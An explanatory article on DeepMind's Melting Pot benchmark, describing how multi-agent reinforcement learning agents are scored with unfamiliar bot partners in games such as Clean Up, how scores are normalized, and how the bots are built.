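# Scoring agents against unfamiliar partners: Melting Pot's evaluation protocol and its influence

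## Why agents that do well together may fail with strangers

Melting Pot is a set of test environments for artificial agents that act in groups. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, released it in July 2021. Researchers train a group of agents in one of its games, then score them in the same game with players they have never met. Earlier work mostly reported how well agents did among themselves. The two scores can differ greatly because of how these agents learn.

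### Clean Up, a game for seven players

In a multi-agent game, several players act at once in a simulated world, each seeing only part of it and collecting its own rewards. Clean Up, one of Melting Pot's games, has seven players, an orchard and a river. A player earns one point for every apple it collects. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, and the dirtier the river is, the more slowly apples grow. Beyond a certain level, none grow at all. (Both of the main Melting Pot papers misprint this relation, so that apples seem to grow faster when the river is dirtier.) Players can clean the river only at short range, so they have to leave the orchard to do it, and cleaning earns no points. Players can also fire a beam that removes anyone it hits from the game for 50 steps of the 1,000-step episode.

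The game predates Melting Pot. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced it with five players. In that version, each episode starts with the water just too dirty for apples to grow, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans.

A player's policy is the rule that turns what it has seen and done so far into probabilities for its next action. Its return is the total reward it can expect over an episode. In reinforcement learning, an agent starts with a more or less random policy, acts and collects rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the actions that led to reward more likely. Nobody gives the agents the rules. In most Melting Pot games, an agent sees an 11-by-11-square patch of the map, with nine rows ahead of it and one behind, and has to work out the rest by trial and error. DeepMind's first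 test agents each had a billion steps to do this.

Clean Up is a social dilemma, meaning that each player gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. A player does best by picking apples while somebody else cleans the river, but if all seven players do this, the apples stop growing. Hughes and colleagues define such dilemmas formally for games with $N$ players. When $\ell$ players cooperate, $R_c(\ell)$ is the average return of those who cooperate and $R_d(\ell)$ is the average return of those who don't. Universal cooperation must give a higher return than universal defection, $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$, and a higher return than being the one cooperator whom everybody exploits. Defecting must also give a higher return than cooperating, either when few players cooperate (which they call fear) or when many do (greed).

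Whether a video game meets these conditions is hard to work out on paper, so Hughes and colleagues measured it. They trained some agents without the ability to clean, which forced them to free-ride, and gave the others a small share in the group's reward to encourage them to clean. They compared the returns for different mixtures of the two and found that Clean Up met the conditions.

### Partners as training data

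In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself or with other agents that are learning alongside it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is attractive because the partner improves whenever the agent does, so the practice gets harder at the right pace without anyone planning it. In a game like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this is enough to produce strong play against any opponent. It guarantees much less when players also have to coordinate, because there are usually many ways of doing well together and training may settle on one that no outsider would expect.

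Suppose that seven agents, sharing their rewards during training, divide the labour in Clean Up so that two always clean and five always eat. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) reports that apples grow best when two players clean at once, so the group's average return will be high. But the five eaters have never had a reason to learn to clean. If strangers who also eat replace the two cleaners, the river fills with pollution and all seven players are left without apples. The map and the rules are the same, but the five can no longer rely on others to clean, which was as constant during their training as the position of the walls.

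The central observation of *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) is that one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment. No single fixed habit does well across the Clean Up tests in Melting Pot 2.0, because the best behaviour depends on the other players. In one test, three trained agents join four players who clean and rarely eat, so the trained agents should eat. In another, four trained agents join three players who never clean. The trained agents must do all the cleaning, preferably at the same time, so that apples appear faster than the free riders can eat them. A third test includes a player who cleans only while at least two others are cleaning.

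A self-play score is the average reward of agents playing only with members of their own population. It measures how well agents do with the partners they trained with, and Leibo and colleagues treat it as a training score. Researchers in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, have long distrusted training scores. A program that sorts photographs may do well on the ones it learned from because it has memorised their quirks. Researchers therefore judge the program on photographs kept out of training, as in the ImageNet collection. Melting Pot's unfamiliar players correspond to those photographs, since the agents meet them only in the test. Without such a test, Agapiou and colleagues warn, researchers may mistake agents growing "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior" for progress. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had already measured this kind of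 overfitting in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

Labelling another thousand pictures to test an image classifier takes little work, whereas a new test for a single game-playing agent can take as much work as designing a new computer game. When a game has several players, testers can create a new task more easily by changing the other players. Leibo and colleagues call the game world without its players a substrate and the unfamiliar players a background population. Each test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population.

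The analogy between unfamiliar partners and held-out test pictures is weaker in one respect. Test pictures normally come from the same pool as the training pictures, so the test score estimates how well the program will do on other pictures from that pool. There is no such pool of strangers, so somebody has to choose which ones the agents will meet, and the score depends on that choice.

### How large the gap can be

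Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, trained agents to cook together in a cramped kitchen. Agents trained by a standard method scored 18.49 with their training partners and 2.99 on average with ten unfamiliar ones. Collisions were a large part of the problem. The trained agents and their new partners blocked each other 28% of the time, about 18 percentage points more than before any training, so practice with one partner had made them more likely to get in the way of others. Agents trained with a learning rule discovered by computer search scored 9.96 with the unfamiliar partners, so the size of the drop depends partly on the training method.

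Luo and Li also swapped partners within a navigation task to find out where a team's improvement came from. In short training runs with the discovered rule, the team's return rose by 1.07. When they paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained version, the return was 0.12 lower than when both agents were untrained, so by this measure the agent's own skill had declined.

The evidence from driving is more mixed. Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated cars purely by self-play. The cars collided in 1.0% of runs among copies of themselves and in 2.7% among replayed recordings of human drivers. They caused collisions in only 2.1% of the runs with recordings, since a replayed vehicle follows its recorded path whatever happens and may hit a car from behind. Guiding the training with half an hour of human driving lowered this rate to 0.7%, which suggests that even a small amount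 of data on strangers' behavior can help considerably.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe a stalemate in which a car trained through self-play pulls out to pass the vehicle in front, meets an oncoming car, and both brake and stay stopped. Their cars got stuck in 17% of test scenarios. In some of those cases, the car instead stopped halfway round a tight bend, probably because it had trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, that had no such bends. Unfamiliar roads and unfamiliar drivers both lower the score here, and separating their effects takes some investigation.

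In announcing Melting Pot, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) distinguish changes in the physical environment, such as weather or lighting, from changes in the behaviour of other individuals, which they consider at least as important and much less studied. Agents may train in a substrate (the physical environment) for as long as their designers like, so an unfamiliar map can't explain why they do badly with unfamiliar partners in a scenario. Social generalization here means performing well with unfamiliar partners in a familiar physical environment.

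Self-play does not always fail this way. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested five driving agents from separate training runs, and they succeeded about as often when paired with one another as when paired with their own copies. All five came from the same training method, so they were only mildly unfamiliar to one another, and we can infer little about how they would fare among human drivers or a competitor's cars. Still, the result means that failure with strangers has to be measured case by case rather than assumed.

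### The self-driving fleet

Leibo and colleagues also use cars to explain what Melting Pot is supposed to evaluate. A manufacturer wants to build a fleet of self-driving cars that each make their own decisions. It doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road, among human drivers and competitors' vehicles, or sell so well that they soon become the majority. The proportion might even change from one day to the next, for example if a competitor recalls its product.

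That last remark was a thought experiment in 2021. Hogan's November 2026 news report, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes something close to it. California regulators barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways, and later that month Waymo suspended interstate driving nationwide. Other drivers on those roads now meet a different mix of traffic.

From the example Leibo and colleagues derive three requirements. Agents from the population, singly or in groups, must:

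1. perform well across a range of social situations in which individuals depend on one another;
2. interact effectively with unfamiliar individuals, who may be human;
3. pass a universalization test, that is, give a good answer to the question "what if everyone behaved like that?"

Agents need to handle a range of situations because social life involves more than dilemmas. Melting Pot's games range from pure competition to those in which everybody wants the same thing, and a habit that succeeds in one game may be ruinous in another. Self-play scores do not test the other requirement, that agents also do well with unfamiliar individuals.

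Unlike the other tests, universalization places an agent with copies of itself rather than with strangers. In Clean Up, seven copies of an agent that only eats apples would earn nothing once the apples ran out, and seven copies of an agent that only cleans would earn nothing at all. Yet either agent may do well in a team where teammates do the other job. A population can therefore have a high self-play score and still consist of agents that would do badly in a group of their own copies.

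Waymo ran into a version of this problem in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. This had worked well in smaller outages. This time the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, the requests piled up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. A commentary from Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which may be hard to resolve if each car is treated as independent. The parallel is loose, because part of the bottleneck was the handling of the requests, but a precaution that was sensible for one car caused trouble when the whole fleet took it at once.

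The universalization test has since dropped out of sight. On the project's current web page Google DeepMind lists only the other two requirements.

### Releases

The first version of Melting Pot, which DeepMind announced on 14 July 2021, had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, for two to sixteen players. Melting Pot 2.0 followed in 2022 with over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, and it supported games in which players have different roles. According to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, a copy of the project's release notes, version 2.0.0 replaced all the original substrates, bots (the members of a background population) and scenarios. Scores from 2021 and 2022 therefore come from different tests, even where a game kept its name. In June 2024 the developers added scenarios from a 2023 public contest, and a later release corrected one of these and deleted another that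 was a duplicate.

A score among strangers may measure social skill better than a score among familiar partners. Whether Melting Pot's score does so depends on how it combines the rewards of different players, who builds the bots and what habits they give them, and whether training methods would rank the same with different bots. Researchers could already measure cooperation before 2021, so what did Melting Pot add? And now that people run language models as agents in groups, how has it influenced the evaluation of those agents? Which evaluations test them with partners they have not met, which adopted only part of the protocol, and which still fill every seat with the same model?

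## How a scenario is assembled and scored

Melting Pot scores a training method by the agents it produces. Researchers run the method on a substrate for as long as they like to produce a population of agents. The evaluation software seats some of these agents among bots, runs a number of episodes and averages what the agents earned. Leibo and colleagues define each step mathematically. The rule for filling the seats can make a team that did well in training score poorly, even without unfamiliar partners.

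### Training on the substrate

A training method $F$ takes a substrate $\mathcal{M}$ and produces a focal population $f$, the agents under evaluation. Formally, $f$ is a probability distribution over policies, which in practice means a set of trained agents and a rule for picking among them. For the 2021 benchmark runs, DeepMind trained one agent for each seat in the game and gave each the same chance of being picked. Researchers train a separate population for every substrate because what players can see and do differs between games.

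The protocol allows almost any training method, provided that nobody trains on the test scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues sum up the rule as "anything goes". Researchers may change the rewards, or give agents information during training that they will not have in the test. OPRE, one of the methods DeepMind tried, uses the other players' observations in training to estimate how well an agent is doing. But a policy that relies on such information to choose its actions will do badly in the test.

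The test is zero-shot, so the agents' parameters stay fixed throughout. Their behaviour can still change within an episode, because a policy takes into account everything the agent has seen and done so far. An agent may start cleaning the river after 100 steps in which nobody else has, but only if it learned to do so in training.

### Filling the seats

Each scenario specifies which seats belong to the focal population. Leibo and colleagues write this as a binary vector $\mathbf{c} = (c_1, \ldots, c_N)$, with a 1 for each focal player and a 0 for each bot. For Clean Up with four focal players and three bots, the vector could be $(1,1,1,1,0,0,0)$.

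In team games, the focal players' team assignments matter as well as their number. Capture the Flag, for example, has two teams of four. Four focal players can form one team against a team of bots, so every player has familiar teammates. If the four were split between the teams, they would have to cooperate with unfamiliar bots and compete against each other. Version 1.0.3 corrected the assignment of focal players in team games, according to release notes reproduced on ecosyste.ms.

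The software then draws a policy for each seat, from the focal population $f$ if $c_i = 1$ and from the background population $g$ if $c_i = 0$. The draws are independent, so one agent may fill several seats, but in DeepMind's training runs no agent took more than one seat in an episode. Since version 2.1.0, the software has drawn new bots at the start of every episode.

With the bots in place, the $m$ focal players are in effect playing an $m$-player game. The bots' behaviour is part of the rules of that game, like the rate at which apples grow.

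### The focal per-capita return

The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average total reward of the focal players:

$$\bar{R} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c_1 R_1(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + \cdots + c_N R_N(\boldsymbol{\pi})}{m}\right], \qquad \pi_i \sim \begin{cases} f & \text{if } c_i = 1 \\ g & \text{if } c_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $N$ is the number of seats and $m$ the number of focal seats.
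- $\pi_i$ is the policy in seat $i$, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the whole line-up of $N$ policies.
- $\pi_i \sim f$ means that the software draws the policy from the focal population, and $\pi_i \sim g$ that it draws a bot.
- $R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi})$ is the total reward that player $i$ can expect over an episode with that line-up.
- $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the line-ups that the draws might produce.

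Multiplying by $c_i$ removes the bots' rewards from the sum, and dividing by $m$ rather than $N$ removes the bots from the head count.

Here is an invented example. In Clean Up, four focal players join three bots that never clean. Averaged over many episodes, the focal players earn 40, 60, 50 and 50 apples, and each bot earns 120. The focal per-capita return is

$$\frac{40 + 60 + 50 + 50}{4} = 50.$$

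The average over all seven players would be $(200 + 360)/7 = 80$. The focal players do all the cleaning while the bots eat most of the apples, and the score counts only the apples left for the focal players.

Researchers estimate the expected values by averaging over episodes. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that the final round of the 2023 Melting Pot contest used 80 episodes for most submissions and 20 for eight of the weaker ones.

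### Why a fixed division of labour scores badly

Consider again the seven agents of which two always clean and five always eat. In training each has one seat, so every episode has exactly two cleaners, the number at which apples grow best. In a test with four focal seats, each seat has a 2/7 chance of getting a cleaner, whoever fills the others. The probability of getting $k$ cleaners is

$$P(k) = \binom{4}{k}\left(\frac{2}{7}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{5}{7}\right)^{4-k}.$$

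| Cleaners among the four focal players | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 1% |

If the three bots are free riders, nobody cleans in about a quarter of the episodes, so the apples stop growing. Another 42% have one cleaner, which Leibo and colleagues consider too few to keep apples growing quickly. Only a quarter have two cleaners, as the focal players had in training.

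This would happen even without the bots. If the software filled all seven seats with independent draws from the focal population, 32% of episodes would have exactly two cleaners and 9% would have none. A low score in a scenario may therefore mean that agents failed to cope with an unusual selection of their own teammates, rather than with strangers.

The penalty is intentional. A training method doesn't control which of its agents will play together, so it can't assign jobs in advance. The agents can still divide the work, but only during the episode. An agent that cleans when too few others are cleaning, and otherwise eats, is useful in almost any group. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, suggest that in a game like Clean Up all agents should spend some time on each job.

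Whether this test is fair depends on the application. Nobody chooses which self-driving cars will meet at a junction, so it makes sense to require that any group of them can coordinate. But a warehouse operator who buys a matched set of robots can easily keep them together, and Melting Pot would give those robots a low score for depending on that.

### Resident, visitor and universalization modes

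A scenario is in resident mode if the focal players outnumber the bots, and in visitor mode if the bots outnumber them. Allelopathic Harvest, a farming game for sixteen players, has scenarios of both types. Its field holds 348 berry plants in three colours, and players can replant unripe berries in another colour. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability $5 \times 10^{-6} \times b$, where $b$ is the number of berries of its colour. Berries therefore ripen three times as fast in a field of one colour as in one split evenly among the three. Players earn two points for a berry of their favourite colour and one point for any other.

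In one visitor scenario, four focal players who prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green. Four players can't turn the field red against twelve, and trying would only slow the ripening for everybody. Their best option is to plant green and accept one point per berry. Visitor scenarios often test whether agents can recognise the local convention and follow it without further training.

In the game's resident scenario, fourteen focal players play alongside two bots that may plant the wrong colour. The focal players should defend their own convention, if necessary by firing a beam that freezes an offender for 25 steps. Resident mode tests whether the cooperation that developed in training continues when a few outsiders are present.

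A high score in resident mode may be weak evidence of how well a player deals with strangers, since most of its partners are familiar. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, two players must guard an orchard's two entrances together. In one resident scenario, both players who start inside are focal, and Agapiou and colleagues point out that the pair can do well by cooperating only with each other. The matching visitor scenario has a single focal player, who needs a stranger's help to hold the orchard.

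Trivedi and colleagues argue that a population must do well in both modes because its designer, like the maker of the self-driving fleet, doesn't know how many of its agents will be present. One agent that takes too much from a shared resource may do no harm in a large group, but ten may destroy the resource. Some scenarios fall between the two modes, including those with equal numbers of focal players and bots, which Leibo and colleagues call half-and-half, and any two-player game with one of each.

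In universalization mode, the software draws one policy from the focal population and puts a copy of it in every seat, so there are no bots. The team of two cleaners and five eaters would always fail, because every player would be a cleaner or every player would be an eater. Independent draws would usually produce a mixture.

In Metabolic Cycles, a chemistry game from the 2021 release, players carry molecules around to keep two food-producing cycles running, and have to combine by-products of both to renew the energy supply. Agents trained with OPRE averaged 237.9 in self-play and between 138.6 and 177.6 in the four scenarios with bots, but only 1.5 in universalization mode. Leibo and colleagues conclude that some agents had specialized and depended on others to behave in a particular way. The bots and the independent draws exposed this much less clearly, presumably because most line-ups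 still contained agents or bots that could do the tasks the specialists didn't.

Universalization requires no unfamiliar partners, so researchers could include it in training, and it would then no longer test generalization. Leibo and colleagues kept it to diagnose failures. Agapiou and colleagues define only the resident and visitor modes for version 2.0.

### Roles in version 2.0

The first version fully supported only games in which all players have the same kinds of observations and actions. Version 2.0 gives each seat a role, $r_i$, which determines what the player in that seat can see and do. In Daycare, for example, one player is a parent and the other a child. The parent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs but can't tell which fruit the child likes. The child knows what it likes but can pick only from shrubs. If the child goes 200 steps without eating, it has a tantrum and leaves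 the game for 100 steps, during which the parent earns nothing.

Researchers now submit a set of policies for each role, written $f(\cdot \mid r)$, and the software fills each focal seat with a policy trained for that seat's role. It also chooses the bots by role, from $g(\cdot \mid r)$. The score is still the average over the focal players. Neither the bots nor the combination of roles in a scenario is known during training.

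Roles allow some specialization. An agent can learn only to play the parent, because the software never assigns it the role of child. But it has to be able to deal with both a child that persistently points to what it wants and one that mostly looks after itself. When several players share a role, the software still draws each of them independently, so the predators in a hunting game can't rely on a particular agent to guard the exit.

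A scenario can also use roles to put strangers on only one side of a relationship. Fruit Market has apple farmers, who are good at growing apples but prefer to eat bananas, and banana farmers with the opposite skills and tastes. In one scenario, all eight apple farmers are focal and all eight banana farmers are bots. Each focal player has familiar colleagues but must trade with unfamiliar bots at a price the bots will accept.

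### Why the main score leaves out the bots' rewards

Agapiou and colleagues rejected total return as the main score because it doesn't work for every game, though in the Clean Up example the average over all seven players, 80, might measure cooperation better than the cleaners' 50. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is another's loss, so the total is zero however well anybody plays. One such game is Running with Scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players first gather their weapons. Against a bot that always chose rock, the agent DeepMind had trained for that scenario won 0.39 points on average. The bot must have lost 0.39, so the total was zero, the same as in a match between two players acting at random.

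For the 2023 contest, Trivedi and colleagues defined cooperation in terms of social welfare, the sum of all players' returns. They chose scenarios in which agents could pursue their own goals while promoting social welfare, but they ranked the entries by focal return.

The drawback of the focal score is that agents can raise it at the bots' expense. In one visitor scenario of the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma game, a single focal player joins seven bots that nearly always cooperate. When two cooperators meet, they earn 3 points each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 4, and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting therefore raises the focal score by one point per encounter but lowers the pair's total from 6 to 4. Leibo and colleagues describe exploiting the bots as the rational objective in this scenario.

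To detect such effects, Leibo and colleagues propose the bots' own per-capita return as a secondary measure. With the same symbols as before, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(1-c_1) R_1(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + \cdots + (1-c_N) R_N(\boldsymbol{\pi})}{N-m}\right].$$

In the invented Clean Up example it is 120. If another population also earned 50 per player but left the bots with 20 each, perhaps by repeatedly removing them with the beam, the main score would be the same and the secondary score far lower. Leibo and colleagues see such a drop as a possible warning of how agents would affect people outside their own group. But the bots' return would also fall if the group drove off free riders to protect a shared resource, which may be exactly what it should do.

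In the 2021 runs, bots usually earned more alongside agents that had shared their rewards during training than alongside selfish ones. The main exceptions were games such as Metabolic Cycles and the cooking games, where the reward-sharing agents had not learned the task and so were little use as partners. Leibo and colleagues left out zero-sum games, where any gain for the focal players hurts the bots by definition. They also left out resident scenarios, which have few bots to average over, so these results don't cover situations like the Clean Up example.

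Neither average reflects how evenly a group shares its rewards, though Leibo and colleagues suggest a separate measure of equality among the bots. Focal returns of 200, 0, 0 and 0 would give the same score of 50 as returns of 40, 60, 50 and 50. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge the problem in Commons Harvest: Closed, where a few agents can each take over a room full of apples and shut out the rest. A population that learned to take turns might harvest the same amount and share it more fairly, but it would score no higher.

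### Putting the scores on a common scale

Raw returns differ too much between games for a simple average to be useful. The agent that won 0.39 points in Running with Scissors was doing well, while the best agent in one Clean Up scenario earned 722.6. DeepMind therefore rescales the focal per-capita return in each scenario by min-max normalization:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{R} - \bar{R}_{\min}}{\bar{R}_{\max} - \bar{R}_{\min}}$$

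Here $\bar{R}_{\min}$ and $\bar{R}_{\max}$ are the returns of the worst and best agents that DeepMind ran on the scenario. The worst is often an agent that chooses its actions at random. The best is often an exploiter, an agent trained directly on the test scenario for up to a billion steps. If the random agent earns 10 in the invented Clean Up example and the exploiter 90, the normalized score is

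$$\frac{50 - 10}{90 - 10} = 0.5.$$

The focal players scored halfway between random behaviour and an exploiter trained with these bots. The best possible return is unknown, and the exploiter's return is only a rough guide to it, so this score doesn't mean the focal players did half as well as possible. In the real 2021 scenario with three free riders, for instance, the exploiter earned nothing.

The scale also depends on which other agents are in the comparison. If another training method had earned 110 in the example, it would replace the exploiter as the best agent, and the same 50 apples would score only 0.4. When researchers normalize over all the agents compared, every score lies between 0 and 1. The 2023 contest instead used the best and worst results from the 2022 benchmark as fixed reference points. Tešić and colleagues explain that a score above 1 in the contest means an entry beat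 the best of those earlier agents, and a score below 0 means it did worse than the worst of them.

The contest's organisers initially mixed up the two pairs of reference points. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, explains in its *Evaluation Score Update* that the leaderboard had used the random agent and the exploiter in every scenario, even where they were not the worst and best. AIcrowd recalculated the scores and expected no significant change in the ranking. The correction can't change the order within a single scenario, because it shifts and stretches every entry's score in the same way. But the overall ranking averages many scenarios, so two close entries could in principle swap places if the correction stretches scores more in some scenarios than in others.

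## How the unfamiliar partners are built

The quality of a scenario depends on its bots. The easiest way to make them would be to run self-play several times from different random starting points and use the resulting agents. *PopGen* (2026) illustrates why this gives a poor range of partners. In one of its games, players must meet at one of four landmarks. Populations of four separately trained agents covered only 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one of the five populations all four agents had settled on the same landmark. Four random picks would cover 2.7 on average, so separate training runs add variety only by chance. In Overcooked, a cooking game, the self-play agents mostly put onions in the pot and rarely fetched a dish or scooped soup. An agent tested with them would seldom meet a partner that does the serving.

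To build Melting Pot's unfamiliar partners, Leibo and colleagues choose a behaviour and then train a bot to produce it. They divide the work into three steps: specification, training and quality control.

### Specification

A substrate's software registers an event whenever something notable happens, such as one player eating an apple or hitting another with the beam. Events can depend on who was involved and where it happened. Designers can attach an extra reward, called a pseudoreward, to any event, whether or not the game itself rewards it.

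The bots have an easier task than focal agents because the designers use information that focal agents never get. In Capture the Flag, for example, the bots earned 1 point for hitting an opponent, 2 for hitting the opponent carrying the flag, 3 for returning a dropped flag to base, 5 for picking up the other team's flag and 25 for capturing it. They lost 25 when the other team captured their flag. A focal agent in the same game has to learn from the image on its screen and the game's own reward, which goes to the whole winning team.

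Designers can also shape a bot through its training partners. For Commons Harvest, where patches of apples die if players pick every apple, Agapiou and colleagues made pacifist bots by penalizing them each time they fired the beam. They made more aggressive bots by training them, with no special reward, alongside others that were rewarded for firing. These more aggressive bots learned to shoot readily while still pursuing apples.

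The designers sometimes made partners just by selecting from a set of trained agents. For the 2022 version of Allelopathic Harvest, they picked the agents that planted green berries most often to serve as the green-planting bots. For the cooking games, they used a skilled chef, an earlier, half-trained copy of the same chef, and a third partner that never moves.

### The puppet method

A single reward can't easily produce a bot that cleans the river when others are cleaning and eats otherwise. For such cases, the designers use a puppet, which is a neural network that can pursue several simple goals and is steered by a short hand-written script.

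In training, the network receives a goal, such as cleaning or eating, along with what it sees. The goal changes at random intervals, and the network earns a reward for following the current one. Inside the network are several sub-policies, $\pi_z(a \mid x)$, each giving the probability of action $a$ after observations $x$. The network blends them:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_z \alpha_z(e)\,\pi_z(a \mid x), \qquad \alpha(e) = \mathrm{SoftMax}(e).$$

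Here $e$ is a list of numbers that the network learns for each goal. SoftMax turns the list into positive weights $\alpha_z$ that add up to 1. Changing the goal therefore changes the blend. The designers don't assign a sub-policy to each goal, so two goals can share one, such as a sub-policy for walking around the map.

During a test, the script tracks the game's events and sets the goal using if-then rules. Changing a few numbers in a rule can greatly change how a bot behaves. In Coins, two players collect coins of two colours, and a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour. One bot in the 2022 release retaliates after a single such loss by taking coins of both colours for 100 steps. A more generous bot retaliates only after three such losses within 150 steps.

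Simple rules can also have odd effects in a group. In the 2021 version of Chicken, players choose between an aggressive strategy, hawk, and a peaceful one, dove. Two hawks who meet earn nothing. One scenario has six bots that play dove until a partner plays hawk against them, then play hawk against everyone, including one another, for the rest of the episode. A single offence therefore soon turns all six into hawks. People who can tell who cheated them would probably respond more selectively.

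### Training and checking bots that will meet strangers

Like the agents they test, the bots learn among particular partners and may behave strangely among others. A reciprocator that gets stuck behind an unfamiliar player no longer tests whether that player can sustain cooperation. The designers can't solve this by training the bots with the focal agents, because those agents may not exist until years later and training together would make the bots familiar to them.

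Leibo and colleagues therefore used stand-ins for focal agents. For Running with Scissors, they trained specialists in rock, paper and scissors alongside "free" bots that received only the game's ordinary reward. The free bots were likely to develop much as focal agents would, so the specialists could get used to such players. These stand-ins typically don't appear in the finished scenario.

For quality control, each candidate bot plays 10 to 30 episodes with other bots whose behaviour is fixed. The candidate has usually trained with some of them but not others. The designers reject any bot that fails to bring about an event it was trained to cause.

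This check will catch a cleaner that doesn't clean, but it is less likely to catch one that stops cleaning when a focal player does something no bot ever did. In the 2023 contest, for example, Trivedi and colleagues received a set of hand-written policies whose agents began Clean Up by lining up along the western wall, which stand-ins that learn from the game's rewards are unlikely to do.

In the cooking games, it can be hard to tell which side has failed. In the scenarios with a skilled chef, an agent that chose its actions at random scored higher than any of the trained agents. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the random agent stayed out of the chef's way, while the trained agents interfered. The protocol counts this as a failure by the focal agents, which is partly fair. But the low scores also reflect the chef bot's difficulty adapting to unfamiliar partners, because a chef that could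 work around a clumsy partner would have produced more soup.

### The bots in Clean Up

The 2021 version of Clean Up has seven scenarios with bots:

| Bots | What the bots do | Focal players | What the focal players should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 altruists | Clean and rarely eat | 3 | Eat |
| 3 free riders | Eat and never clean | 4 | Do all the cleaning |
| 4 turn-takers | Clean for 250 steps, eat for 250, and repeat | 3 | Clean while the bots eat, and eat while they clean |
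| 4 turn-takers | The same, but eat first | 3 | The same |
| 1 reciprocator | Cleans if at least one other player does | 6 | Always have at least one player cleaning |
| 2 suspicious reciprocators | Clean if at least two other players do | 5 | Start with two cleaners, then keep at least one |
| 1 suspicious reciprocator | Cleans if at least two other players do | 6 | Always have two players cleaning |

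The turn-takers expose different mistakes depending on whether they clean or eat first. If they clean first, an agent that chooses its job only once, at the start, will choose to eat and will still be eating when the bots leave the river. If they eat first, an agent that permanently stops cooperating after meeting free riders will never find out that these bots take turns.

With two suspicious reciprocators, the focal players have to start the cooperation and keep it going. Each bot cleans only when it counts at least two other players cleaning, so it takes two focal cleaners to start them. Once both bots are cleaning, they count each other, and one focal player can go back to the orchard. If the remaining focal cleaner also leaves, each bot counts only one other cleaner and both stop. It then takes two focal players to restart them. Focal players who take turns cleaning must therefore overlap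 their shifts so that at least one of them is always cleaning.

A lone suspicious reciprocator joins two focal cleaners as a third, although two cleaners are usually more efficient. An agent may have sensibly learned to return to the orchard whenever it sees more than two players cleaning. If it does so here, the bot sees only one other cleaner and leaves too, so only one player is still cleaning. The focal players have to notice how the bot behaves and accept an extra cleaner.

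Agapiou and colleagues changed these bots in version 2.0. The turn-takers now switch every 200 steps. One kind of reciprocator now waits for two other cleaners instead of one, and the other kind waits for three instead of two. A new "nice" reciprocator cleans for the first 200 steps whatever the others do. In another new scenario, two focal players join five suspicious reciprocators. According to the published description, the focal players have to start the cooperation with at least three cleaners. Two players can't do that, so the description must be mistaken.

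### How much work the method saves

Leibo and colleagues call Melting Pot scalable because reinforcement learning automates part of test-making. The number of scenarios roughly tripled between the first two versions, which supports this claim. Nobody had to program a bot to find the river, aim at the pollution or walk around other players. Given the right script, a network that has learned to clean and eat could in principle play every part in the Clean Up table. The designers can create more scenarios by changing the number of bots or mixing different kinds, but they have to train new bots for every substrate.

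People still have to decide which behaviours are worth testing, express them as rewards or rules, and check the results. The scenarios are also less varied than their number suggests. Two of the seven in Clean Up differ only in whether the bots clean or eat first, and another two differ mainly in whether they include one or two suspicious reciprocators.

For the 2023 contest, Trivedi and colleagues used the method to produce 51 new scenarios for four games, varying features such as the number of focal players and the mix of reciprocators and bots that follow a convention. They later suspected that the new scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had expected, and recommended more varied designs. The method makes it easy to vary an existing idea, but someone still has to think of each new kind of social situation.

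Later tools automate more of the process. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing agents with new partners, also trains bots by rewarding events, then selects the test partners from those bots in a separate step. Researchers still use event rewards. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), a list of weights on kitchen events defines each bot. In a game about making burritos, the weight on plating ingredients can be 20 or −30, so one bot seeks out the job and another avoids it. The list of events for Overcooked came from *ZSC-Eval*, but someone first had to write it.

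Language models may take over some of the work of specifying bots' behaviour. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that designers could describe a behaviour in ordinary language and have a model write the reward code. This could help most with behaviours that are easy to describe but hard to express as rewards for specific events. Designers would still have to think of the behaviours, such as suspicious reciprocation, and check that the trained bots show them.

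### Bots that don't learn

The bots' parameters, like those of the focal agents, stay fixed during a test. A reciprocator responds to what others do within an episode, but it follows the same rule in every episode. This makes comparisons between training methods fair, since each method faces the same bots. Leibo and colleagues expect Melting Pot to improve as designers build new bots with better learning methods. But adding new bots also makes new scores incomparable with older ones, as it did in 2022.

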